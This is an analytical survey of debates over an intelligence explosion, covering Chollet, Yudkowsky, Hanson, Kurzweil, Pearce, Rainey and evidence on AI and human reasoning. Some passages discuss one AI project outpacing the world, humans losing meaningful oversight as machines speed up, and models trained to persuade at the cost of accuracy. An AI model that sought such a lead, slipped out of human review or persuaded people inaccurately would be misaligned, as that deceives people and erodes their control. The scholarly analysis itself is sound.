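The systems theorist Francis Heylighen made one version of this argument in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers had suggested that researchers could first build advanced AI inside a sealed simulated world and study it there before letting it affect the real one. Heylighen doubts that a superhuman mind would develop there, because he thinks intelligence grows out of a constant, rich exchange with the surroundings, in which a creature acts, senses the result and adjusts. In his view, a closed program would have too little to learn from, however long it ran. He expects superhuman intelligence to arise instead in a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the Global Brain.

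He is clearly right about some kinds of knowledge. No chemist can tell by thought alone whether a new drug will damage the liver. But a machine cut off from the outside world can learn other things very well. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human player. It could do this because the rules of Go can be fully programmed into a computer, which let it practice on real games without outside input.

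AI research falls between Go and medicine. A program that rewrites its own training code can run each change and measure the result, so it might improve its own software a great deal without learning anything new about medicine. Heylighen's objection seems to apply more to what a machine cut off from the outside world could become good at than to whether it could improve.

Developers usually connect their systems to the outside world by letting them search the web, run programs and operate laboratory equipment, and users supply a stream of new problems. This provides the contact with the world that Heylighen demands, but relying on it means accepting his argument that intelligence needs such contact. Some of that contact is slow, since a cell culture takes days to grow however fast the AI monitoring it runs.

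### Culture before cleverness

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) expects machines to become much more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that this would be enough to let them control human fates. He thinks intelligence explains less of human success than people assume. The missing part of the explanation, in his view, is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone.

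His evidence comes from explorers. In 1846 two British ships became stuck in sea ice at King William Island. The crews were well equipped, and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, yet all of them died on an island that the Netsilik Inuit consider rich in resources. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there about fifty years later and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In Australia in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition copied how Aboriginal people ground the seeds of the nardoo plant for food, but missed the first step, which was roasting them. The food satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths.

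Levy concludes that nobody is clever enough to invent a way of life like the Netsilik's from scratch. It grew from many small improvements, and one person may not even be able to learn all of it. People can also use a technique successfully without knowing why it works, which is one reason children copy adults so faithfully, more faithfully than chimpanzees do in an experiment he cites.

Copying can make a group far more inventive than any of its members. Suppose a technique has twelve steps, and anyone who knows the steps so far has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next. A lone inventor starting from nothing has a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding all twelve. A hundred people who copy whatever works will almost certainly find at least one step per generation, so their descendants will have the whole technique within about twelve generations. If everyone's ability doubled, to a one-in-five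 chance per step, a lone inventor would still have only a one-in-244-million chance of finding all twelve. But with a nine-in-ten chance per step, a lone inventor would succeed more than a quarter of the time.

Franklin's crew were near the bottom of this range. Their fate is good evidence that human intelligence can't replace culture, but it is little evidence about whether a much greater intelligence could.

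Levy considers whether machines might lack the biases that make individual people poor judges of their own ideas. He replies that any thinker needs shortcuts, however fast its processors are, because even choosing a restaurant could involve endless considerations, such as the price, the weather and the distance to the next destination. Some biases may also be useful in a group, because people who defend their own theories too stubbornly are often good at finding the faults in other people's.

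Machines might also absorb human culture from books and journals. Levy thinks this would give them a lasting advantage only if the world then stopped changing. Otherwise they would have to keep adding to what they had read, though he sees no obstacle in principle to their doing so. They might even improve the process by which culture accumulates, leading to what he calls a cultural ratchet.

After this concession, Levy's argument counts only against an explosion driven by processing power alone, because a cultural ratchet among machines could accelerate too. His remaining reason for optimism is that groups reason better when their members differ, which would give machines a reason to keep people around as research partners. This seems a weak guarantee, since he admits that machines might produce enough diversity among themselves.

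### Chollet and the limits of a brain

The AI researcher François Chollet drew a stronger conclusion in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation. A human brain is adapted to a body with hands and a moving head, and might not survive a few days in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human company can't acquire language later. He thought most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He concluded that a future AI, like a single person, could not design something more intelligent than itself.

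In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers Chollet's essay passage by passage. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky argues that most possible problems have no pattern, but the actual world is full of patterns, so some methods work far more widely in it than others.

He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting an unfamiliar coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2). The table compares three methods on a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. The first is a fixed method that always predicts a 73 per cent chance of heads. The second is Laplace's rule, and the third is Laplace's rule with a built-in prejudice, calculated as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already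 come up.

| Flips seen | Fixed method | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule with a prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 73% | 7.8% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 7.1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 7.0% | 7.7% |

Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed method because it does well with nearly any biased coin. A person is even more general and would notice a repeating pattern such as head, tail, tail, which Laplace's rule cannot represent. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble either the first column or the last. If it resembles the last, a human brain in an octopus would eventually learn to control its body.

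He concludes that a need for experience doesn't imply a need for a lot of it. That is true, but the table also shows how much a wrong assumption can slow learning. Yudkowsky says the prejudiced rule could learn the right answer after about a thousand flips, but by then its estimate is still nearly twice the true figure. Ten thousand coin flips are easy to collect, but ten thousand clinical trials would take longer than any intelligence explosion would allow.

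Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with very high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly alike. If a new mental ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Complex new abilities therefore spread to the whole species or not at all. Nobody could tell from the most intelligent chimpanzee that people can walk on the Moon, and the most intelligent human may be just as poor a guide to what machines can do. This reply convincingly answers Chollet's objection, but it isn't a reason to expect superhuman machines.

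Children raised without human contact are also weaker evidence than they seem. Human babies have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. Yudkowsky points out that engineers might find another way to provide what human contact provides, just as they build with steel although no animal has steel bones.

His argument against Chollet's view of civilisation is less secure. He claims that human groups pool their intelligence badly, citing the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four masters. But Kasparov had a long tradition of chess to learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without such a tradition, but it had a perfect simulator of the game, and most of science has nothing comparable.

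They also disagree about what holds AI research back. Chollet says human brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that running the researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold, while giving them computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. He offers no data for either number. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra experiments, would support Chollet.

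Chollet says physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees but blames human bureaucracies. He then cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress at best linearly in practice. Economic growth does refute a claim that general, but it happened partly because of more people and more capital, so it is poor evidence that a machine could grow as fast with a fixed supply of both.

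In 2017, Chollet could still say that every AI system was extremely narrow. Language models now write programs, translate and answer medical questions, so that part of his case is much weaker. But critics of a single scale of intelligence point out that these abilities don't have to improve together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a very capable system may fail at an obvious task and still have general intelligence, and that a brilliant score on an IQ test doesn't imply broad ability. This position is easier to defend than Chollet's denial that general intelligence exists.

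In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes intelligence as cognitive ability from intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks arguments for an explosion often shift from one to the other. The distinction applies to Yudkowsky's remark that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. People do have a vastly greater ability to achieve goals, but no one could build a nuclear weapon without mines, reactors and thousands of colleagues. On Vinding's view, better cognition would improve only one of many contributors to that ability. Chalmers had seen part of this problem, so he required a link between the ability that explodes and the abilities people care about. Vinding's distinction shows how much Chalmers's argument depends on that link.

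### Many small improvements

Hanson's objection in his debate with Yudkowsky concerns the economy more than the nature of minds. He accepts that superintelligent machines will exist but denies that one small project could improve its own system fast enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping its main improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest historical case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson says it is hard to imagine better conditions for a takeoff. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having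 become radically more productive even at improving tools. Its members had the key insights, but making useful tools also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart improved everything except the researchers themselves. People have used science and writing to think better, but the human brain has stayed the same. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the designer itself. He adds that natural selection, working with roughly constant force, produced humans from their ancestors without taking exponentially more time for each step. Hanson objects that this is a new and untested theory of history, whereas his own forecasts rest on what economists already know about innovation.

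Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time over whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) summarizes Hanson's position after the debate. He thinks the main question is how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are, and he expects few large ones because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, improving it should take a great many of them. He adds that AI researchers rarely find a new design that isn't a rearrangement of old ones, and that their successes tend to come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

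He also explains humanity's lead over chimpanzees without assuming a better brain design. Culture gives only small benefits until a species has enough language, free hands and range of movement to support it, and then the benefits grow quickly. Chimpanzees gained nothing from human culture because they couldn't copy it, whereas latecomers to farming and industry gained a good deal by copying those who started earlier.

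Hanson also draws a comparison with companies, according to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with him. Google's software gave it a great advantage in its own industry but not over every other firm in the world economy. Hanson thinks intelligence may be as divided as industry, so an insight that helped with one kind of thinking would not help much with the rest.

How far a project gets ahead depends on how quickly others can copy it. Suppose one project has 1 per cent of the world's research resources and doubles its productivity every month, while nobody else improves. It will do more research than everyone else combined in under seven months. If rivals copy every improvement after two months, the project is never more than four times as productive as they are, and its share of the world's research stays at about 4 per cent. But if productivity doubles every week, a two-month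 delay gives the project a more than 400-fold advantage, enough to do more research than everyone else combined. The same delay produces a larger lead when improvement is faster, so Hanson's argument depends on copying speeding up along with research.

He says that large jumps, widely useful techniques and long-kept secrets are each quite rare. A comment on *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), which quotes him, makes the fair point that the first two may occur together, since self-improvement is both widely useful and likely to produce a large jump.

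Events after the debate have favoured Hanson on some points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, finds that AI systems converged on a few shared designs, as he expected, so an improvement to one often helps many others. Yudkowsky had thought that improvements would mostly stay where they were made. He had also guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the computing power used in leading projects doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, about a 65,000-fold rise, and most of the progress relied on that growth. The review finds Yudkowsky more accurate on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had considered promising and that language models have since far surpassed.

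Commenters on the review disputed several of its verdicts. One noted that developers mostly train new systems from scratch and reuse very little, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Another argued that models can pool what they have learned by averaging their internal settings only if they began training together. Sharing published methods is easier, but companies can stop publishing.

Hanson does expect acceleration, and his argument is mainly about who would share in it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him expecting AI to bring a period of much faster economic growth after a transition of roughly a decade, and perhaps another such change a year or two later. It questions his grounds for extending past trends in this way. An economy that did grow like this would satisfy the general form of the singularity hypothesis, even if no single machine had far surpassed the others.

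### Machines with an inheritance

Levy and Chollet compare machines with people who lack other people's knowledge. Language models start with a great deal of that knowledge, because developers train them on what people have written. A model would not have to rediscover how to build a snow house if somebody had described it well enough.

But writing doesn't contain everything. A machine relying on a description of nardoo that left out the roasting would be as unaware of the danger as the explorers were, unless it knew enough chemistry to recognize it. Much of what engineers know about running a chip factory has never been written down either. Machines might learn it by working alongside the engineers, but this takes time and requires the company's permission.

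A system can also absorb a culture without adding to it. In 2023, a commenter on the review of the debate could still say that the most useful systems mostly imitated human experts and created little new knowledge. AlphaEvolve's improvements to training code are a modest counterexample, since later systems benefit from them.

Because developers can copy a trained system, a population of machines could pass on discoveries much more easily than people do. But identical copies would be less useful for making new discoveries. In the example of the twelve steps, a hundred people succeed because they try different things, while a hundred copies that all think of the same things have no better chance than one. An extra copy helps more if it differs more from the others, whether through training, experience or randomness in how it works.

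James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas envision such a society in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and institutions. They expect the next leap to come from large populations of people and AI agents that specialize, argue and check one another's work, rather than from a single godlike mind. Heylighen and Levy also see intelligence as social, but they take this as a reason to doubt a machine intelligence explosion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also want rules and institutions for these populations, modelled on markets and organizations, because training each agent to please its user won't make the whole society behave well.

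They cite evidence that reasoning models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, improve partly by producing a kind of debate among several points of view before answering. This supports their claim that argument helps thinking, but it also suggests that one system can do some of the arguing by itself. If so, the society might need fewer people than they hope.

### Chips, factories and robots

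AI still needs bodies and industry, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* includes in two feedback loops that extend beyond software. In the chip-technology loop, AI also takes over research into better chips and the machines that make them. The same number of chips then provides more computing power, which can run more AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the power stations and equipment those factories need. The additional chips run more AI, which can direct more construction.

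Each wider loop removes an obstacle that would stop a narrower one. If software research runs short of computing power for experiments, better chips supply more, and if chip designs approach a physical limit, factories can still make more chips. Wider loops are also slower and involve more of the world. One company might keep a software explosion to itself, but advanced chips depend on specialist firms in several countries, and building many more factories takes a large industrial base. Hanson's expectation of shared growth therefore fits the wider loops better than the software loop.

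Another Forethought paper, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describes how physical production might develop. At first, AI directs human workers' physical labor. Later, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, machines manufacture at the molecular scale, if that proves possible. The paper estimates that once AI can do all the thinking, robots and factories using roughly current technology could reproduce themselves in about a year or less.

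An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. At 3 per cent a year, a typical rate for the world economy, it would grow by about a third. Annual doubling would not require the robots to become more intelligent. It is exponential growth, so the growth rate would stay constant, but the rate would rise if the robots also used their larger economy to shorten the doubling time.

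How fast robots could expand the economy would depend on the slowest thing they had to reproduce. If robots could copy themselves in a year but a new copper mine still took ten years to open, growth would slow when the existing mines could no longer supply enough copper, unless the robots found a substitute or needed much less. They would also need land, electricity and permission to build. Until robots can replace human workers, growth will also depend on people, who can follow better instructions immediately but can't double their numbers in a year.

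## The case that human and machine minds change together

In the previous arguments, robots and automated researchers work beside people or replace them. Other writers expect people to change along with their machines. They think a singularity would transform human reasoning, and perhaps the human species. They disagree about whether the change would be in people's tools, their brains, their genes, or the kind of unit on which natural selection acts.

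### Intelligence amplification

Intelligence amplification means raising people's effective intelligence by giving them better tools, rather than building a separate intelligent machine. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a detailed programme for it. He hesitated before adopting the term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby because he did not plan to make the brain itself cleverer. He wanted to improve the whole system of a person, their tools, language and working methods, and the training needed to use them, and he held that the amplified intelligence belongs to that system.

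To show how much a tool can affect thought, Douglas Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing became slower, larger and less precise. He suggested that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments, even if its people had the same brains as ours. By contrast, he expected that a machine that let writers quickly copy and rearrange old drafts would lead them to attempt more complicated trains of thought.

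Hanson cites a plan to use tools to improve tools. Researchers would start with tools for computer programmers, pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to pursue the next ones. This resembles recursive self-improvement, except that a person takes part in every cycle. He saw no reason why the gains should not match those in personal travel since horses and sailing boats, which amount to somewhat less than a hundredfold when measured by speed. A gain of that size would transform intellectual work, but it falls short of the thousandfold gains that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have in mind.

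Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building decision aids that take guidance from their users as well as giving it. He also considered direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but tapping it would take an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes.

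Brain implants have so far advanced more slowly than AI, although Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be the easier route. Developers have built machines that write and program, while implants remain medical devices for small numbers of patients. Amplification in Vinge's broader sense, which includes the internet and ordinary software, has advanced much further.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. Enhanced humans might become a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

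### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects the tools to move inside the body. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the last to create something new:

1. Physics and chemistry, in which atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology, in which DNA stores it.
3. Brains, which store patterns in networks of neurons.
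4. Technology, which people create by combining abstract thought with hands.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, which begins the singularity.
6. The spread of this merged intelligence from Earth through the universe.

He supports the sequence with a graph of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The graph shows how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as steady acceleration. He reports the same pattern in fifteen lists of key events compiled by different people.

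The graph is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since it happened, so recent events must have short gaps after them. People also remember the recent past in more detail. Kurzweil counts the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate milestones fourteen years apart, but a historian a million years from now might count them as one. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias if their compilers all shared it.

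The fifth epoch depends on nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Kurzweil expects billions of them to enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly fixed, while the machine part would at least double in power every year. If the machine part started at a thousandth of the biological part and doubled yearly, the two would be equal after about ten years, and after twenty the biological part would supply about a thousandth of the total.

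Kurzweil agrees that unenhanced people could not keep up, and expects most of civilisation's intelligence to be nonbiological eventually. But he argues that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come from human designs and continue human civilisation. This argument depends partly on how he defines "human". Someone who asks whether people will still matter in 2100 probably wants to know whether anyone living now, or their children, will have a part in events, and calling the machines human doesn't answer that.

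Kurzweil also expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail by about 2025, and to base intelligent software on that knowledge. Capable software arrived roughly when he predicted, but developers produced it mainly by training on human writing. Scientists still lack the detailed understanding of the brain that the merger would need, and no one has built the nanobots.

### Pearce's biological route

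In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) thinks people could start their own intelligence explosion by rewriting their genes. Parents could select or edit their children's genes, and those children would grow up more intelligent and edit their own children's genes more skilfully. Pearce expects this to take hundreds or thousands of years. Adults could also edit genes in their own cells, including brain cells, and begin the next round of edits without waiting for a new generation.

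AI would help at each step. Pearce imagines people using specialised programs to repeatedly simulate and adjust a genetic change before trying it on themselves. Better AI would allow better edits, and the improved people would build better AI. He therefore expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

One of Pearce's own examples shows how hard this would be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person could offset this by altering a gene that regulates sensitivity to pain. But each correction may have its own side effects, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly.

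He admits that long-term trials in people would take decades and that controlled trials are difficult because almost everyone is genetically unique. Simulation could shorten the work only if it accurately predicted how a living brain behaves, and researchers would need data from living brains to check that it did. This loop has a long generation time. If each round took twenty years and improved people's research ability by 10 per cent, the gain after a century would be about 61 per cent. An AI system that improved by 10 per cent every year would gain as much in five years.

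Pearce also argues that digital computers show no sign of consciousness, and that an intelligence without it would lack much of what a mind can do. If he is right, people would have a reason to stay involved. But the lack of consciousness would not stop an intelligence explosion as Chalmers defines it, because his definition considers only behaviour.

Pearce shares Vinge's worry about safety but reaches a different conclusion. He considers unmodified human nature, with its inherited taste for violence, a greater threat than runaway AI, and wants people to edit it. His proposal assumes that the first people able to edit themselves would choose to become gentler.

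### Three meanings of "evolution"

These authors all write about evolution, but the word covers three processes that work at very different speeds.

| Process | What changes | How a change is passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | How common each gene variant is in a population | Parents pass genes to their children |
| Cultural evolution | Skills, customs and ideas | People copy and teach one another, whether or not they are related |
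| Deliberate design | A product, a program or an edited genome | Designers choose what to keep in the next version |

Genetic evolution is slow compared with the spread of techniques and software. A gene variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies of itself in each generation than its rival would take about 920 generations, or some 23,000 years, to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. A useful technique can spread through a profession in a few years, and a software company can update every copy of a program overnight.

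The processes can also combine. Pearce's gene editing is deliberate design, but if it changes eggs or sperm, those changes can be inherited. The biologist Paul Rainey compares retraining a language model and keeping the improvements to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Kurzweil's epochs include all three processes, so his claim that evolution is accelerating doesn't imply that human genes are changing faster.

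### Major evolutionary transitions

In a major evolutionary transition, units that used to live and reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit. The standard list, by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, includes separate genes joining into chromosomes, single cells giving rise to animals and plants, and solitary insects forming colonies in which most members never reproduce.

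The complex cell, which makes up every animal and plant, is the clearest comparison with AI because it formed from unrelated partners. Well over a billion years ago, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, began to live together. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. The mitochondrion lost most of its genes and can no longer live alone. When the cell divides, both partners pass to the daughter cells together, so natural selection favours cells in which the combination works well.

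In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of an online book published by the research programme Antikythera, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AI marks another evolutionary transition. He takes three features of such transitions from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry: the smaller units can reproduce only as part of the whole, they divide the labour, and the whole has new ways of storing and passing on information.

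Most of his evidence concerns people's dependence on technology. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with nothing and return three days later with food, which few New Yorkers could do. A high-altitude nuclear explosion that destroyed electronic equipment would not have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924, when only half of its households had electricity, but he thinks it would now cause mass deaths. He sees AI as the next layer of this mutual dependence between people and machines, because machines now do complex thinking as well as routine control.

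### Whether people and AI qualify

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) are more cautious. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they argue only that people and AI could come to function as a single individual on which selection acts. Rainey's later paper sets a demanding test for such an individual, requiring that combinations of people and AI vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. The table adds this condition to the three that Agüera y Arcas uses.

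| Condition | Cell and mitochondria | People and current AI |
|---|---|---|
| The parts divide the labour | Yes | Yes, in some kinds of work |
| There is a new way to store and pass on information | Yes | Yes |
| The parts can reproduce only together | Yes | No |
| The whole has offspring that resemble it | Yes | No |

People have children without AI, and a company can copy a model without creating a person. The two conditions that people and AI do meet are not enough to make them a new kind of individual, since people and writing met them thousands of years ago. Rainey classes language and tools as things that changed human evolution without creating such an individual.

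The disagreement is partly about definitions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major evolutionary transitions ends with the change from primate societies to human ones through language, although people in those societies still have their own children. Agüera y Arcas can therefore cite a precedent for a looser standard, under which individuals can still reproduce independently after a major transition. But meeting this looser standard shows only that a change is important. It gives no reason to expect a loss of independence like that of mitochondria, which resulted from selection on the whole cell.

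Rainey considers three ways people and AI might come closer to a transition. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change the conditions under which people live and have children. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with people. In the third, children reliably inherit AI systems from their parents.

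Rainey (2023) had already described a simple form of the third in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Society gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Suppose half of all families have an assistant that helps them raise 2.2 children on average, while the others raise 2. If children always inherit their parents' type of assistant, about 72 per cent of families will have the first type after ten generations. Selection would then be acting on the pairing of family and machine.

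The example also shows why this is not happening now. Ten generations last about 250 years, and a family with the worse assistant would download the better one long before then. Once everyone can copy the best system, children's assistants resemble their parents' no more than anyone else's, so the pairing is not inherited and selection cannot act on it. Companies that replace their models every few months make such inheritance even less likely. For the pairing to be inherited, a law or custom would have to tie each system to a family line.

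Rainey's example of businesses seems more realistic. If a company's routines, training and decision rules were in a portable AI system, the owners could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit workers. The new business would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour businesses that copied themselves well. Workers would keep their jobs if they followed the system's routines. This process could run much faster than human reproduction, but it would select among businesses and would not directly change anyone's genes.

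The people who created AI would not necessarily control the result. Rainey warns that they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. In a worse biological precedent, some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils have escaped the animal in which they arose and now spread from one animal to another as separate, harmful lineages. Something that starts inside a lineage can therefore become its component, partner or parasite. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey is setting out how to recognise a transition, not predicting one.

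### What AI does to human reasoning

People and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual without forming a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a single mind would require. People's reasoning could also change a great deal without any evolutionary transition, and researchers can already measure some of these changes.

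Rationality here means forming well-supported beliefs and making choices that serve one's own aims. AI could improve one of these and damage the other. It could also improve the answers people give while weakening their ability to find answers without it.

The best evidence of improvement comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became better.

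This evidence is observational, so other changes in training may have contributed. A program also judged the moves, which favours players who learned to play like programs. But Go has a clear aim and the programs beat people at it, so playing more like them is mostly a sign of playing better. Professionals normally play without computer help, which suggests that they had learned something themselves.

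Students who get answers too easily may learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version designed to give hints rather than answers, and a third had only books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes. The hint-giving version largely prevented this harm.

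The two results are compatible. Go players compared their own decisions with better ones and then had to play alone, while many students could copy a solution without working it out. On this evidence, the effect of AI on unaided reasoning depends heavily on whether people still have to do the reasoning. But the Turkish experiment covered one school subject for a short period, so it can't show what happens to people who use AI for twenty years.

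Neither study measures how AI affects people's beliefs about contested issues. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Additional training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

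Good evidence ought to change minds, so persuasion does not in itself harm rationality. The finding about accuracy is more worrying because a company or government that trained a model to persuade as strongly as possible might leave people with more arguments but worse-supported beliefs, and they might not notice.

All these studies concern cultural change or individual learning. The Go study comes closest to showing a population changing together with its machines, because new moves spread among professionals within a few years. None of the studies measures whether people who use AI have more children, or whether those children inherit anything from the partnership, so they provide no evidence of a major evolutionary transition. They also don't show that general reasoning is improving. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years, test them regularly without AI, and see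 whether gains in one subject carry over to others.

### The slow part of the partnership

Even if AI makes people better thinkers, they may become the slow part of any partnership with machines, and whoever runs it may then remove them. By Kurzweil's figures, signals travel at least three million times as fast in a machine as in a brain. A business that waited for human approval at every step could lose to a competitor that didn't.

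Chess provided a practical test of Vinge's proposal for teams of humans and computers. Garry Kasparov played the first prominent match between such teams in 1998. In an online tournament in 2005, two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Since then, programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

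Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to make the results worse where the AI was better.

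Engelbart's programme requires only that a person with tools do better than the same person without them. The objection concerns whether a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. Amplification can therefore succeed completely without securing people a place in the partnership. The experiments leave some hope that people can still contribute, because many tested fixed arrangements in which a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between options.

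One reply is that people needn't take part in every step. They can set a machine's aims and check some of its decisions for mistakes without slowing it down. If the machine makes one decision a second and a person needs ten minutes to review one, a single reviewer can check one decision in 600. But if the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the same reviewer can check only one in 60,000. People would formally remain in charge, but they would know less and less about what the machine was doing.

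Kurzweil and Pearce reply that people would speed up too. Their reply holds only if human enhancement keeps pace with AI, and so far AI has improved much faster. In Kurzweil's version, people keep pace because the biological part of their minds becomes an ever smaller share of the whole, until removing it would have little effect on the rest.

The history of mitochondria suggests that a subordinate part can last a very long time if the whole depends on it, but that dependence can end. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska et al., 2016) describes a chinchilla gut microbe whose ancestors had mitochondria and lost them completely. The microbe gets energy in another way, and genes acquired from bacteria do the other essential job that mitochondria used to do. By analogy, people would be safe in a partnership with machines only as long as nothing else could provide what they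 contribute.

Unlike mitochondria, people can see the change coming and make rules about it. A law could require human approval for certain decisions even when this slows a company down, as laws already do for signing contracts and prescribing drugs. According to a German science news service (idw) press release about Rainey and Hochberg's paper, whether people and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship. Such rules would have to withstand competition from places without them, the same pressure that led Vinge to doubt that any government could ban the technology.

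## Whether brains or culture made humans powerful

Humans alone went from living much like other apes to remaking the planet, and both sides of the dispute about machine intelligence cite this change as evidence. If better brains caused it, better machine minds could cause another change as large, but if the cause was shared knowledge, intelligence alone would give a machine much less power. Levy argued for shared knowledge mainly by citing the deaths of explorers, but fossils, experiments and population records are also relevant.

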